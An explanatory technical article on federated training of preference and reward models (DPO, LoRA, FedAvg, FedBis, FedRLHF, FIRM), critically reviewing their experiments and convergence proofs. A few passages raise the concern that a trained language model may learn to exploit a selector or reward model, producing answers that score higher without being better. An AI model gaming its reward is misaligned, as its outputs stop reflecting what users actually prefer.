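# Federated and on-device training of preference and reward models

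## What is trained, and why leave the preferences on the device?

Federated training of preference and reward models teaches a language model what people like without collecting their choices in one place. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and a company stores the comparisons and trains a model on them. In the federated version, each comparison stays where the person made it, on a phone or on an institution's own computers. That machine does a share of the training and sends changed model parameters to a coordinating computer, which averages the parameters from many machines and sends the average back. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning for data on phones. Researchers have tested its application to human comparisons almost entirely in simulation, on public datasets and with small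 models.

### What one choice gives away

Someone tells an assistant that they have been sleeping badly, and the assistant shows two replies. One suggests regular hours, less caffeine and a visit to a doctor if the trouble lasts. The other recommends a prescription sedative. The user taps the reply about regular hours. (The example comes, slightly changed, from *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026), where it illustrates the records in a public dataset.)

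The app now holds a preference pair: a prompt with two responses and a record of which one the user preferred. The prompt reveals that the user sleeps badly, and the choice may also reveal something, such as a wariness of drugs. In other settings the choice is the sensitive part. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) give the example of investment advisers whose ratings of a model's recommendations expose their strategies, appetite for risk and financial goals. In their mathematics, they treat the prompt and both responses as public and only the choice as private, because they assume that the prompts come from existing public datasets. That assumption is reasonable for paid annotators but wrong for users who write their own prompts.

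A prompt can also reveal more than its subject. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), language models reliably guessed people's politics from forum posts, even posts that were not openly political. Combining several posts by the same person improved the guesses.

Inferring what a person is like from a choice is less reliable. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, asked language models to describe the kind of user who would pick a given response, and got plausible descriptions for both the chosen and the rejected responses. A plausible description can still be wrong. A user who asks what to eat tonight and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" may be a vegetarian, may like the enthusiasm, or may just want a short reply. Some choices reflect no preference at all, because people pick an answer without holding an opinion or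 make up an opinion on the spot, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. One pair therefore proves little about a person. A few hundred pairs from the same person should narrow the possibilities a great deal, which would also make them good training data for that person's own model.

### From pairs to scores

A reward model gives a response a score, and engineers train it so that preferred responses score higher. In practice it is often a language model with one extra linear layer on top, which outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

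$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training then minimizes, over all the pairs,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

Suppose the model scores the reply about regular hours at 1.2 and the sedative reply at 0.4, and the user chooses the first. The model gave that choice a probability of σ(1.2 − 0.4) = 0.69, so the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the user had chosen the sedative reply, the loss would have been 1.17. If the model had scored both replies equally, the loss would have been 0.69 for either choice. Each training step pushes on the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the reply the user rejected, which is 0.31 here and would have been 0.69 for the opposite choice. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and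 with confidence therefore change it very little.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. Two people's reward models can therefore output quite different numbers and still represent the same preferences.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to train a language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the pipeline in three phases. First, engineers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. Second, they sample pairs of answers from it, have people choose between them, and fit a reward model to the choices. Third, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the language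 model can end up producing answers unlike any the reward model was trained on, where the scores mean little. Only the second phase needs the users' choices. Once the reward model exists, a company can run the third phase on its own prompts, so the reward model is a natural part to train on people's devices.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Write π for the language model in training and π_ref for the fixed copy it started from. The loss is

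$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. The substitution follows from the penalized problem in RLHF, whose optimal π is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so the gap between scores is zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. With β at 0.1, a model that has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one has a gap of 0.14 and a loss of 0.63. Training on a pair raises the likelihood of the preferred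 response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly when the model still ranks them in the wrong order.

A binary selector reads two responses together and outputs which one is better. It is an option between the reward model and the full language model, and it takes less compute than the full model.

All of these can have millions or billions of weights, far more than is practical to retrain on a phone. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) instead freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀ of size d × k, the adapted layer uses W₀ + BA, where B has size d × r and A has size r × k, for a small rank r. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288, one forty-eighth as many. The device trains and sends only the adapter weights. B starts at zero, so before training the adapted model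 behaves exactly like the original. If the original is the DPO reference model, switching the adapter off gives π_ref back, so the device needs only one copy of the large weights.

### One round with three clients

A client is a participant that holds its own preference data, and the server is the party that sends out the shared model and combines the results. A client can be a phone, but in some studies it is an annotator, a group or a hospital. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides one round into five steps. The server picks some available clients, sends them the current model, waits while each trains it on its own data, collects the results, and updates the shared model.

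McMahan and colleagues' federated averaging (FedAvg) uses a weighted average to combine the clients' results in the last steps. In a simplified example, the reward model has one trainable number, the weight it puts on brevity. The server sends out 0.50, and three clients train on their own pairs and return three different values.

| Client | Preference pairs | Share of all pairs | Value returned | Share × value |
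|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| New shared value | 100 | 1.00 | | **0.56** |

The next round starts from 0.56, whereas an unweighted mean would have given 0.60. Weighting by the number of pairs makes every pair count equally, so a heavy user counts six times as much as a light one. That may be harmless for spelling or speech, but for preferences, choosing the weights amounts to deciding whose taste prevails.

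If each client took a single gradient step on all of its data, the weighted average would equal one step on the pooled 100 pairs. FedAvg loses this equivalence because its clients take several steps before they report. McMahan and colleagues chose this because they expected exchanging parameters with phones to be slow and the computation on them to be negligible by comparison. With batches of ten and two passes over the data, client 3 takes twelve steps per round and client 1 takes two. During these steps, the clients' copies of the model drift apart.

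Averaging the weights of several neural networks does not necessarily produce a network that works well. Every client therefore starts the round from the same parameters, which keeps the copies close enough for averaging to work in practice. With LoRA, averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately can also lose changes that the clients agree on. For example, suppose A and B are single numbers, so the change to the model is their product. A client with A = B = 1 and a client with A = B = −1 have both changed the model by +1, but the averages of A and B are zero, so the averaged adapter changes nothing. Clients that start from the same A and B and train briefly are unlikely to end up so far apart, but long local training makes this kind of error a risk.

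In the plain version, the server's operator can read all three returned values but none of the pairs. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, can let the operator see only the sum of those values.

The clients in the toy example could train in three ways. In local-only training, client 1 trains a public pretrained model on its ten pairs, without a server or rounds, and uses the result. In federated training of one shared model, every client gets 0.56, although client 1's own pairs pointed to 0.80 and client 2's to 0.40. In federated training with personalization, each client takes the shared model after the last round, trains it further on its own pairs and does not share the result. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies this last design for clients who give opposite answers to the same pair, so that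 no single shared model can suit them all. A company that wants to improve its own language model has to choose one of the two federated arrangements, because local-only training sends nothing back to the company.

### Phones and institutions

Researchers call the setting cross-device when the clients are phones or similar devices, and cross-silo when they are a few organizations such as hospitals or banks. Avent and colleagues estimate that typical cross-silo projects have 2 to 100 clients and cross-device ones have up to ten billion. A typical cross-device project trains on 50 to 5,000 devices per round and runs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. With so many devices available, a given phone will probably take part only once. Phones join when they are idle, charging and on wi-fi, and 5% or more of those in a round drop out before it ends. A hospital's server is nearly always reachable,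 can take part in every round, and can store data between rounds.

Designs that need clients to keep state between rounds or take part in every round suit hospitals much better than phones. A simulation in which all forty clients are available in every round resembles a cross-silo setting, whatever the clients are supposed to represent.

### The reasons for it, and the shortage of pairs

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, give both of the usual arguments. One is privacy. A user's questions and choices are sensitive, most people would rather not hand them over, and European and Californian privacy law, in their reading, forbids training on such data without explicit consent. (European law also recognizes grounds other than consent, so that is a strict reading.)

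How much privacy the method can offer depends on where the responses are generated. Wu and colleagues picture a language model that generates both responses on the phone, so the company never receives the prompt. If a model in a data center generates them, the company already has the prompt and both responses, and only the user's choice between them is left to protect. Zhang and colleagues analyze a similar case, in which the prompt is public and the choice is private.

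The other argument is about whose preferences a model learns. RLHF data mostly comes from paid labelers or from another language model that ranks the answers, and Wu and colleagues worry that neither chooses as ordinary users would. McMahan and colleagues had made the same point about training keyboards on Wikipedia, which is written differently from the messages people send their friends. But labels were easier to get for typing, because the next word a person types is itself the label. A preference pair exists only if the device generates two answers instead of one and the user reads both.

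"Federated" now has a wider meaning. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) redefined the term around users' control over their data, without requiring the data to stay on their devices. In the system described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), phones upload encrypted training data to secure hardware on Google's servers, where the training happens. The older meaning, in which raw data never leaves the client, applies to preference pairs here.

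Keeping the pairs on the device leaves each device with few to train on. McMahan and colleagues expected far more clients than examples per client, and *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) likewise contrasts the small private dataset on a phone with the larger one in an organization. Thirty pairs provide only thirty yes-or-no choices for training the 12,288 numbers in a single rank-8 adapter. This comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because the pretrained model already knows the language and the texts of the responses also carry information. Still, a reward model can learn little from thirty choices about what a person would prefer on the thousands of other questions they might ask. This scarcity is the practical reason to share anything at all, because other people's pairs can teach a model what distinguishes one answer from another, even if those people would have chosen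 differently.

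## What should each device train: a reward model, a selector or the language model?

A phone with thirty preference pairs can use them to train the language model that writes the answers or a smaller model that judges those answers. The choice determines how large a model must fit on the device, how much memory each training step takes, and what work the company still has to do after the last round. In the most demanding design, each device runs the reinforcement learning itself.

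### Training the language model directly

The simplest design has each device train the language model with DPO. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as FedDPO, part of a software library for federated training of language models. In each round, the server sends clients a LoRA adapter for a language model that already follows instructions. Every client trains the adapter for ten DPO steps on its own preference pairs and returns it, and the server combines the returned adapters with FedAvg. The reference model in the DPO loss stays fixed throughout training. After the last round, the company adds the averaged adapter to its language model, which needs no further training.

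They gave two reasons for avoiding a reward model. First, clients would have to finish training it before work on the language model could start, and running two federated jobs in a row is tedious. Second, the reinforcement learning that follows is unstable, and a failed run is hard to debug or restart on other people's machines. The second reason only applies if the clients take part in the reinforcement learning, since a company that runs it in its own data center can restart it as often as needed.

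In their DPO runs, the adapter had 4.194 million weights, or 0.06% of the model's 6.7 billion, which keeps the messages between client and server small. But each device still has to run the whole model on both responses to compute the adapter's update. Every client therefore needs enough memory for the model that the company wants to improve.

Ye and colleagues tested FedDPO in a simulation with five clients, two of them active in each of 100 rounds. One dataset, UltraFeedback, has 62,000 prompts, each with four language-model responses scored by GPT-4. The highest-scoring response counted as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, the starting model scored 4.05. Local-only training on one client's share raised this to 4.35, and FedDPO with plain FedAvg raised it to 4.52. On a second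 dataset, about helpfulness and harmlessness, the share of harmful requests that the model refused rose from 16% to 31% with local-only training and to 39% with FedDPO.

Ye and colleagues also tried three variants of FedAvg. They wrote that every federated method beat local-only training on all five UltraFeedback measures, but in their table only plain FedAvg did. One variant, SCAFFOLD, scored 4.16 on MT-Bench, well below local-only training. The clients were also very different from phones. Each held about 12,400 pairs drawn at random from the same pool, so there was plenty of data for local-only training and preferences did not differ systematically between clients.

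### Why a reward model needs two computation graphs

The alternative is to train a judge on the devices. Wu and colleagues started from the ordinary reward model and objected to how much memory it takes to train. Training software runs a neural network forward and stores the intermediate results of every layer, which it later uses to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. This stored record, called the computation graph, grows with the number of tokens the model reads.

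A reward model reads the prompt with one response and outputs a score, then reads the prompt again with the other response and outputs a second score. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on both. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \ell = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla r(\text{preferred}) - \nabla r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \Delta = r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}).$$

The factor in front depends on both scores, so the software cannot finish processing one response before scoring the other. A standard implementation therefore holds two graphs in memory at once. DPO has the same structure and the same problem. A binary selector takes the prompt and both responses as a single text and outputs "A" or "B", so it needs only one graph.

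However, that graph covers a longer text, so the selector saves only one copy of the prompt. For a forum post of 300 tokens with two summaries of 50 tokens each, the reward model's graphs cover 2 × 350 = 700 tokens and the selector's covers 400. For a question of 20 tokens with two answers of 300 each, the totals are 640 and 620, so the selector saves almost nothing. Chat users often write short prompts and get long replies, as in the second example.

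Engineers can also avoid the second graph without a selector. They first compute both scores without storing a graph and use them to calculate the factor σ(Δ). They then process the responses one at a time, adding up the two parts of the gradient. In the first example, this lowers the peak to 350 tokens, below the selector's peak. It requires an extra forward run for each response.

Wu and colleagues also write that a selector needs much less computation, but they report no timings. They train it on every pair twice, in both orders, so that it cannot learn to favor whichever response comes first. With both orders included, the selector in the forum example processes 800 tokens per pair, compared with 700 for the reward model. The selector's advantage is that it uses less memory, mainly when prompts are long.

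A reward model can rank ten responses with ten scores, while a selector needs 45 comparisons to cover every pair. The selector's choices may also be inconsistent, favoring A over B, B over C and C over A. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, so a selector fits more naturally with DPO, which only needs a label for which of two responses is better.

### How FedBis uses the selector

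Wu and colleagues named their method FedBis, for federated binary selector. It has four steps:

1. The language model on the device writes two responses to each of the user's queries, and the user picks one.
2. The server sends the selector to a few clients. Each trains it on its own pairs and returns it, and the server averages the results. This repeats for hundreds of rounds, while the clients' pairs stay the same.
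3. The server takes prompts of its own, has the company's language model write several responses to each, and runs the selector on every two of them.
4. The company trains its language model with DPO on the pairs that the selector has labeled.

The company's language model never has to fit on a phone, and the selector can be much smaller than the model it helps to train. The selector can also label as many new pairs as the company generates. Those labels add no new information about what people like, and if the selector has learned a bias, such as favoring longer answers, DPO will pass it on to the language model. Wu and colleagues worry that a language model trained against a single selector will learn to produce answers that the selector prefers but that are no better. Their extended method, FedBiscuit, therefore sorts clients into clusters that train several selectors, and combines the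 selectors' votes.

Their averaging formula needs care. With M clients in all and A of them in a round, the new selector is

$$\phi_{\text{new}} = \frac{M}{A} \sum_{m \in \text{round}} p_m\, \phi_m,$$

where φ_m is client m's trained adapter and the weights p_m add up to one over all M clients. If the weights are equal, this is a plain mean. If they are proportional to the number of pairs, the weights within a single round add up to one only on average over many rounds. In the test described next, 5 of 53 clients took part in each round, and the busiest held 14% of the pairs, so that client alone would have received a weight of 10.6 × 0.14 = 1.48. Five clients with hardly any pairs would have shrunk the adapter almost to zero. Dividing by the number of pairs held by the clients in that round, as in ordinary FedAvg, avoids the problem. Wu and colleagues leave the choice of p_m open.

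### The summarization test

Wu and colleagues ran their main test on a public dataset in which human annotators had chosen between two summaries of the same Reddit post. The dataset records who made each choice, so each of the 53 annotators could serve as one client, with between 1 and 12,985 pairs. The experiment was a simulation on one computer and ran for 500 rounds with 5 clients a round, so an annotator took part about 47 times on average, whereas a phone would probably take part once. The annotators had also met from time to time to agree on what makes a good summary, so they disagreed less than ordinary users would.

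The language models were Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B, with 2 and 7 billion weights. The server had another 42,782 posts for the selector to work on. Each finished model then summarized 6,553 other posts, and Auto-J, a language model trained to judge answers, compared each summary with the one a person had written. The win rates were as follows.

| What the clients trained | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
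| Nothing (raw model) | 67.27% | 76.79% |
| The language model, by ordinary fine-tuning | 28.66% | 28.23% |
| The language model, by DPO (FedDPO) | 49.03% | 77.02% |
| A 0.5B selector (FedBis) | 86.69% | 89.63% |
| A 2B selector (FedBis) | 77.34% | 86.22% |
| A 7B selector (FedBis) | 82.56% | 91.87% |

FedBis improved both language models with every selector. The smallest selector, with 0.5 billion weights, gave the best result on Gemma, while a 1.5-billion-weight selector from the same family reached only 82.45%. This is encouraging for phones but hard to interpret, because Wu and colleagues do not report how often each selector agreed with the annotators on unseen pairs. The small selector may judge as well as the large ones, or the quality of the judgments may matter little in this task.

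Wu and colleagues' table does not match their statement that all the baselines fell by at least 20% from the raw model. On LLaMA, FedDPO scored slightly above the raw model. On Gemma, it lost 18 points, or 27% of the raw model's win rate. Ordinary fine-tuning fell by at least 20% on both models.

The judge's scores also call for caution, because it rated the raw models' summaries above the human ones in 67% and 77% of cases, before any training on preferences. Either the Reddit users summarized badly or the judge favors the way language models write. In one sample that Wu and colleagues print, a teenager changes a light bulb for an old man, who gives him a 50p coin. The FedBis summary adds that this made the old man smile, which the post does not mention. This is only one sample, but if preference training had taught the model to embellish, a win rate from an automatic judge would not reveal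 it. Wu and colleagues also saved a copy of the model after each pass over the data and reported the best one, which inflates the result somewhat if they chose it using the test posts.

Their question-answering test gave much smaller differences. Each of 200 simulated clients held pairs of Reddit answers ranked by number of likes. Gemma's win rate against GPT-4 on 805 instructions was 2.40% for the raw model, 3.28% for FedDPO and 4.58% for the best FedBis run. LLaMA's rates, in the same order, were 4.80%, 4.98% and 5.25%, with error margins of 0.41, 0.30 and 0.32 points, so these differences are too small to rank the methods.

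### Why FedDPO did worse

Wu and colleagues suggest that the source of the responses explains FedDPO's weakness. In FedBis, the language model runs DPO on pairs of its own responses, so it learns which of its usual responses are better. In FedDPO, it trains on responses from the clients' dataset, which other writers or models produced. If the model would never have written either response in a pair, it learns little about how to improve its own.

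The experiment does not test this explanation, because FedDPO and FedBis differ in several other ways. FedDPO trains on the annotators' own choices and averages language models from many clients, while FedBis trains one language model centrally on a selector's predictions. The two methods also train on different posts. Wu and colleagues could have pooled the annotators' pairs and run DPO on them centrally to test whether averaging hurt performance. They could also have run the selector on the annotators' original summaries and used those labels for DPO, which would have changed only the origin of the responses.

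Other results suggest that this explanation is incomplete at best. LLaMA and Gemma trained on the same summaries, written by others, and LLaMA did not get worse. Reddit users wrote all the responses in the question-answering test, but FedDPO still scored above the raw model on Gemma and slightly above it on LLaMA. Ye and colleagues trained on responses from a mixture of other language models, and FedDPO improved their model too.

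The mismatch would also largely disappear on real phones if the model on the device wrote both responses, as Wu and colleagues imagine. If that is also the model being trained, FedDPO's pairs consist of its own output. The summarization test is therefore weak evidence about whether FedDPO or FedBis would do better in practice. FedBis still has the advantage that a company can use it when its language model is too large for its users' devices. These tests didn't compare the selector with a federated reward model, so the case for a selector over a reward model depends on the memory argument.

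### Reinforcement learning on every device

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, move all of the training onto the clients. Each client k has a reward that combines two parts,

$$R_k(s,a) = R^0_k(s,a) + \lambda H_k(s,a).$$

The situation s could be a prompt and the text written so far, and the next action a could be the next word. R⁰ is a reward that needs no user feedback, for example for fluent text, H is the user's feedback, and λ sets how much that feedback counts. In each round, a client receives the shared model, generates outputs, collects the rewards, takes τ steps of reinforcement learning and sends back the change in its parameters. The server adds the unweighted average of these changes to the shared model, so a user who gives little feedback counts as much as one who gives a lot.

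As written, the algorithm collects human feedback on every batch of outputs. With the settings from FedBis, 30 steps on batches of 32, one user would have to rate 960 outputs in a single round. A client can avoid this by training a local model of its user's feedback and using that model instead, as Fan and colleagues did in one of their simulations. The device then has to train a reward model on the user's few choices, generate text and train the language model, so this design puts a heavier load on a phone than the others.

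They offer a proof that the method converges. Let J(θ) be the expected reward with parameters θ, averaged over all the clients, and θ* the best parameters. Most of their assumptions are common in this kind of analysis. The gradient changes at a rate of at most L and has a length of at most G, its sampling noise has a variance of at most σ², its average squared length is bounded, and no feedback exceeds H_max in size. One further assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, is much stronger:

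$$2\mu\,\big(J(\theta^*) - J(\theta)\big) \le \|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2.$$

Fan and colleagues assume that the slope must be steeper the further the model is from the best possible reward, which would keep training from getting stuck at a mediocre solution. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for reinforcement learning, and they do not show that it holds for a language model.

Under these assumptions, with learning rate η and K clients, one round satisfies

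$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_{t+1})] \ge J(\theta_t) + \eta\tau\Big(1-\frac{L\eta\tau}{2}\Big)\|\nabla J(\theta_t)\|^2 - \frac{L\eta^2\tau^2}{2K}(G^2+\sigma^2) - \lambda H_{\max}.$$

The last term takes a fixed amount off the guaranteed progress in every round. Near the optimum, the gradient is small, and the inequality no longer rules out that a round makes the model worse. Over T rounds, with η = 1/(Lτ), the result is

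$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta^*) - J(\theta_{\text{avg}})\big] \le \frac{L}{\mu T}\big(J(\theta^*)-J(\theta_0)\big) + \frac{G^2+\sigma^2}{2\mu K} + \frac{L}{\mu}\lambda H_{\max},$$

where θ_avg is the average of the shared parameters over the rounds. More rounds shrink the part with T and more clients shrink the part with K, but neither reduces the part with λH_max. If L/μ is 10, H_max is 1 and λ is 0.1, the model may end up 1 unit of reward below the best one however long it trains. To guarantee a gap of 0.1, λ would have to be below 0.01. A further theorem, on how many samples the method needs, accordingly holds only when λH_max is small. The guarantee is useful only if the users' feedback hardly counts, which defeats the purpose of collecting it.

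This limit probably comes from the proof. Fan and colleagues derive the other terms step by step, then subtract λH_max as a worst-case allowance for human feedback. But J already includes the feedback, since λH is part of every client's reward, and the clients follow the gradient of J. The subtraction is therefore unnecessary. If the inequality was true without it, it remains true but becomes weaker. The term therefore does not support their conclusion that stronger feedback makes training less efficient.

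Elsewhere the guarantee is too optimistic. The clients' copies drift away from the shared model during their τ local steps, and an earlier line of the proof includes a term for this drift, (L/2)η³τ³(G²+σ²). Fan and colleagues drop the term, arguing that η is small. But ητ equals 1/L in the final theorem however small η is, so the dropped term is a constant that neither more rounds nor more clients reduce, and a sound bound would include it.

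Both of their simulations used artificial feedback. In one, ten users from MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, acted as clients. They trained a small neural network, not a language model, to predict whether a user would give a film at least four stars. A program compared each prediction with the user's real rating and returned "too high", "too low" or "about right", or stated a preference between two films. Accuracy rose from 62.86% to 77.71% over five rounds, averaged over five runs. This feedback is a coarser form of the correct answer, so the result shows that the clients can learn from labels together but is little evidence about learning from people's choices. The benefit was uneven across clients. The correlation between the predicted and actual ranking of a user's films was 0.61 for one client and 0.06 for another.

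The other simulation used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and film reviews from IMDb. Five clients, each with about 10,000 reviews, trained it to write reviews with a given sentiment. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and a sentiment classifier on each client simulated the user's feedback. The average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 in five rounds and overtook that of a centralized run after about 1,500 samples. Fan and colleagues used only one random seed, so the lead over the centralized run could be luck.

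The reward in this simulation was λ times the sentiment score plus (1 − λ) times a fluency score, with λ between 0.1 and 0.9 depending on the client. Dividing by 1 − λ gives the form that the theorem uses, with an effective feedback weight between 0.11 and 9. At a weight of 9, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, but the average reward still rose. This fits the view that the λH_max term is an artifact of the proof.

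### Clients with several objectives

A single reward hides conflicts. A more detailed answer to a question about medicines may be more helpful and also more dangerous. Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM*, keep the reinforcement learning on the clients but give each response a separate reward for each objective, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. From these, the client computes one PPO gradient per objective, g₁ to g_M. It then looks for weights w, none negative and adding up to one, that minimize

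$$\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j g_j\Big\|^2 + \beta \|w\|^2.$$

Without the β part, this is an older method called the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which finds a direction that improves all the objectives at once if there is one. Suppose the model has two parameters and the gradients are (1, 0) for helpfulness and (0, 2) for harmlessness. The algorithm gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the combined direction is (0.8, 0.4). A small step in that direction improves both objectives at the same rate, even though harmlessness has the steeper gradient.

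In earlier federated methods, clients sent the server a gradient for every objective and the server balanced them, which multiplies the traffic by the number of objectives unless the clients compress the gradients. In FIRM, each client does the balancing and sends one set of adapter weights, but clients may arrive at different balances by chance. Suppose the model has one parameter, and one client measures gradients of 1.00 for helpfulness and 1.02 for harmlessness. The smallest combination puts all the weight on helpfulness. Another client, with slightly different samples, measures 1.02 and 1.00 and puts all the weight on harmlessness. With β at 0.5, the two clients put weights of 0.52 and 0.48 on helpfulness, so they nearly agree. The step hardly changes in this example, but Nourzad and colleagues argue that in a large model such swings make the clients' copies diverge and weaken the average.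 A very large β would keep the weights equal, so the clients would train on the mean of the rewards.

Their convergence theorem has a term for this disagreement. The term grows with the number of objectives and local steps, and shrinks with larger β and larger batches. Unlike the FedRLHF bound, theirs also has a term for how much the clients' objectives differ, which more rounds do not remove. The theorem covers a simplified version of the algorithm, without PPO, and guarantees only that training approaches a point where no small change improves every objective, which can still be a poor compromise.

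In simulations with eight clients and Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, FIRM scored higher on helpfulness than a method that does the balancing on the server, and similarly on harmlessness. In a run with two clients and no β term, the weights fluctuated erratically, harmlessness stayed low and helpfulness stalled near 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nourzad and colleagues used the same kind of reward model for training and for measuring these results, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the model had learned to exploit the reward models.

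FIRM gives every client public reward models that other researchers trained, so it does not learn from users' choices. To serve private preferences, each client would first need a reward model that reflects its own user, which would have to come from a federated reward model or local training. Nourzad and colleagues gave half the clients a different helpfulness model, and the training curves barely changed. But both models rate general helpfulness, so the clients' objectives differed little.

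## What does averaging do when users disagree?

Clients' preference pairs can differ in two ways. One user may ask about cooking while another asks about tax returns, or two users may read the same two replies and prefer different ones. Wu and colleagues count both as preference heterogeneity. Kim and colleagues separate them, because one shared model can suit users who ask about different things but not users who disagree about the same replies.

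A reward model takes only the prompt and the response as input. If users ask about different things, such as recipes and tax advice, a large enough model can learn scores that suit everyone, though the clients' copies still drift apart during local training, which slows learning. But no scores can suit two users who choose opposite replies to the same prompt, because the model gives each reply the same score for both of them. Training for more rounds or with more clients does not change that.

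### Four users and a joke

Suppose two replies differ only in whether they contain a joke, and each user's reward model has a single parameter, the weight w on humor. The humorous reply scores w and the plain one scores 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user prefers the humorous reply with probability σ(w), which is 0.88 for w = +2 and 0.12 for w = −2.

If two users have strong, consistent, and opposite tastes, one at +2 and the other at −2, and both have the same number of pairs, FedAvg returns 0. The shared model then predicts 50% for every pair, and its loss is 0.69, the same as before training.

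With three users at +2 and one at −2, the average is +1. The model gives the humorous reply a 0.73 probability of being preferred and always ranks it first. That ranking agrees with each of the three users 88% of the time but with the fourth only 12% of the time, which is worse than the 50% a random ranking would achieve.

A company that collected all the pairs on its own server would have the same problem. Humorous replies win 69% of the pooled comparisons, so the best single weight is ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80, and the fourth user still gets jokes. FedAvg weights clients by their number of pairs, so if the fourth user has 300 pairs and the others have 100 each, the fourth user cancels out the other three and the average is 0.

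The same thing happens in models with millions of weights. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 30 clients preferred elementary explanations and 10 preferred PhD-level ones. Each side was split evenly over humor, which made two groups of 15 and two groups of 5. After 200 rounds, the averaged reward model agreed with one of the groups of 15 on 98% of unseen pairs and with one of the groups of 5 on about 10%.

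### Several selectors and a vote

FedBiscuit, the extension of FedBis by Wu and colleagues, trains several binary selectors on different groups of clients. It works in four steps:

1. **Warm-up.** All the selectors start from the same pretrained model. The server trains them one after another, for 50 rounds each, with randomly drawn clients. They come out slightly different because different clients happened to train them.
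2. **Grouping.** The server sends every selector to every client. Each client measures the loss of each selector on some pairs that it has kept out of training, and reports the losses. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss. It then caps the largest group and moves the surplus clients to their next-best selector, until the group sizes differ by at most one. It regroups the clients every 50 or 100 rounds.
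3. **Training.** In each round, a few clients train the selector of their own group, and the server combines their results separately for each group.
4. **Voting.** The server labels pairs for DPO as in FedBis, except that every selector judges each pair and the majority choice becomes the label. The number of selectors is odd, so there are no ties.

Wu and colleagues make the groups equal in size because a selector trained by very few clients would overfit to them, yet its vote would count as much as any other. But equal groups also limit a minority's influence. Suppose three of thirty users dislike humor and the server forms three groups of ten. Even if it puts those three users together, seven people who like humor fill the rest of their group, and the group's average weight is (7 × 2 − 3 × 2)/10 = +0.8. All three selectors then favor jokes. If ten users disliked humor, they would get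 an accurate selector of their own, but the other two selectors would outvote it on every pair.

Voting differs from averaging mainly in that it ignores how strong a preference is. If three selectors have weights of +0.5, +0.5 and −2, their average is −0.33, which favors the plain reply, but a vote favors the joke two to one. Whether voting is fairer depends on whether strong preferences should count for more than weak ones.

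Grouping also puts a heavy load on phones. With 200 clients and three selectors, the server must send 600 selectors each time it regroups, compared with ten in an ordinary round, and it needs a response from every client. The server can also infer something about each client's preferences from the reported losses.

There is a further problem in the formula for combining the results. If p_m is client m's weight, and the weights add up to one over all the clients, the new selector for group u is

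$$\phi_u^{\text{new}} = \Big(1-\sum_{m} p_m\Big)\phi_u + \sum_{m} p_m\,\phi_m,$$

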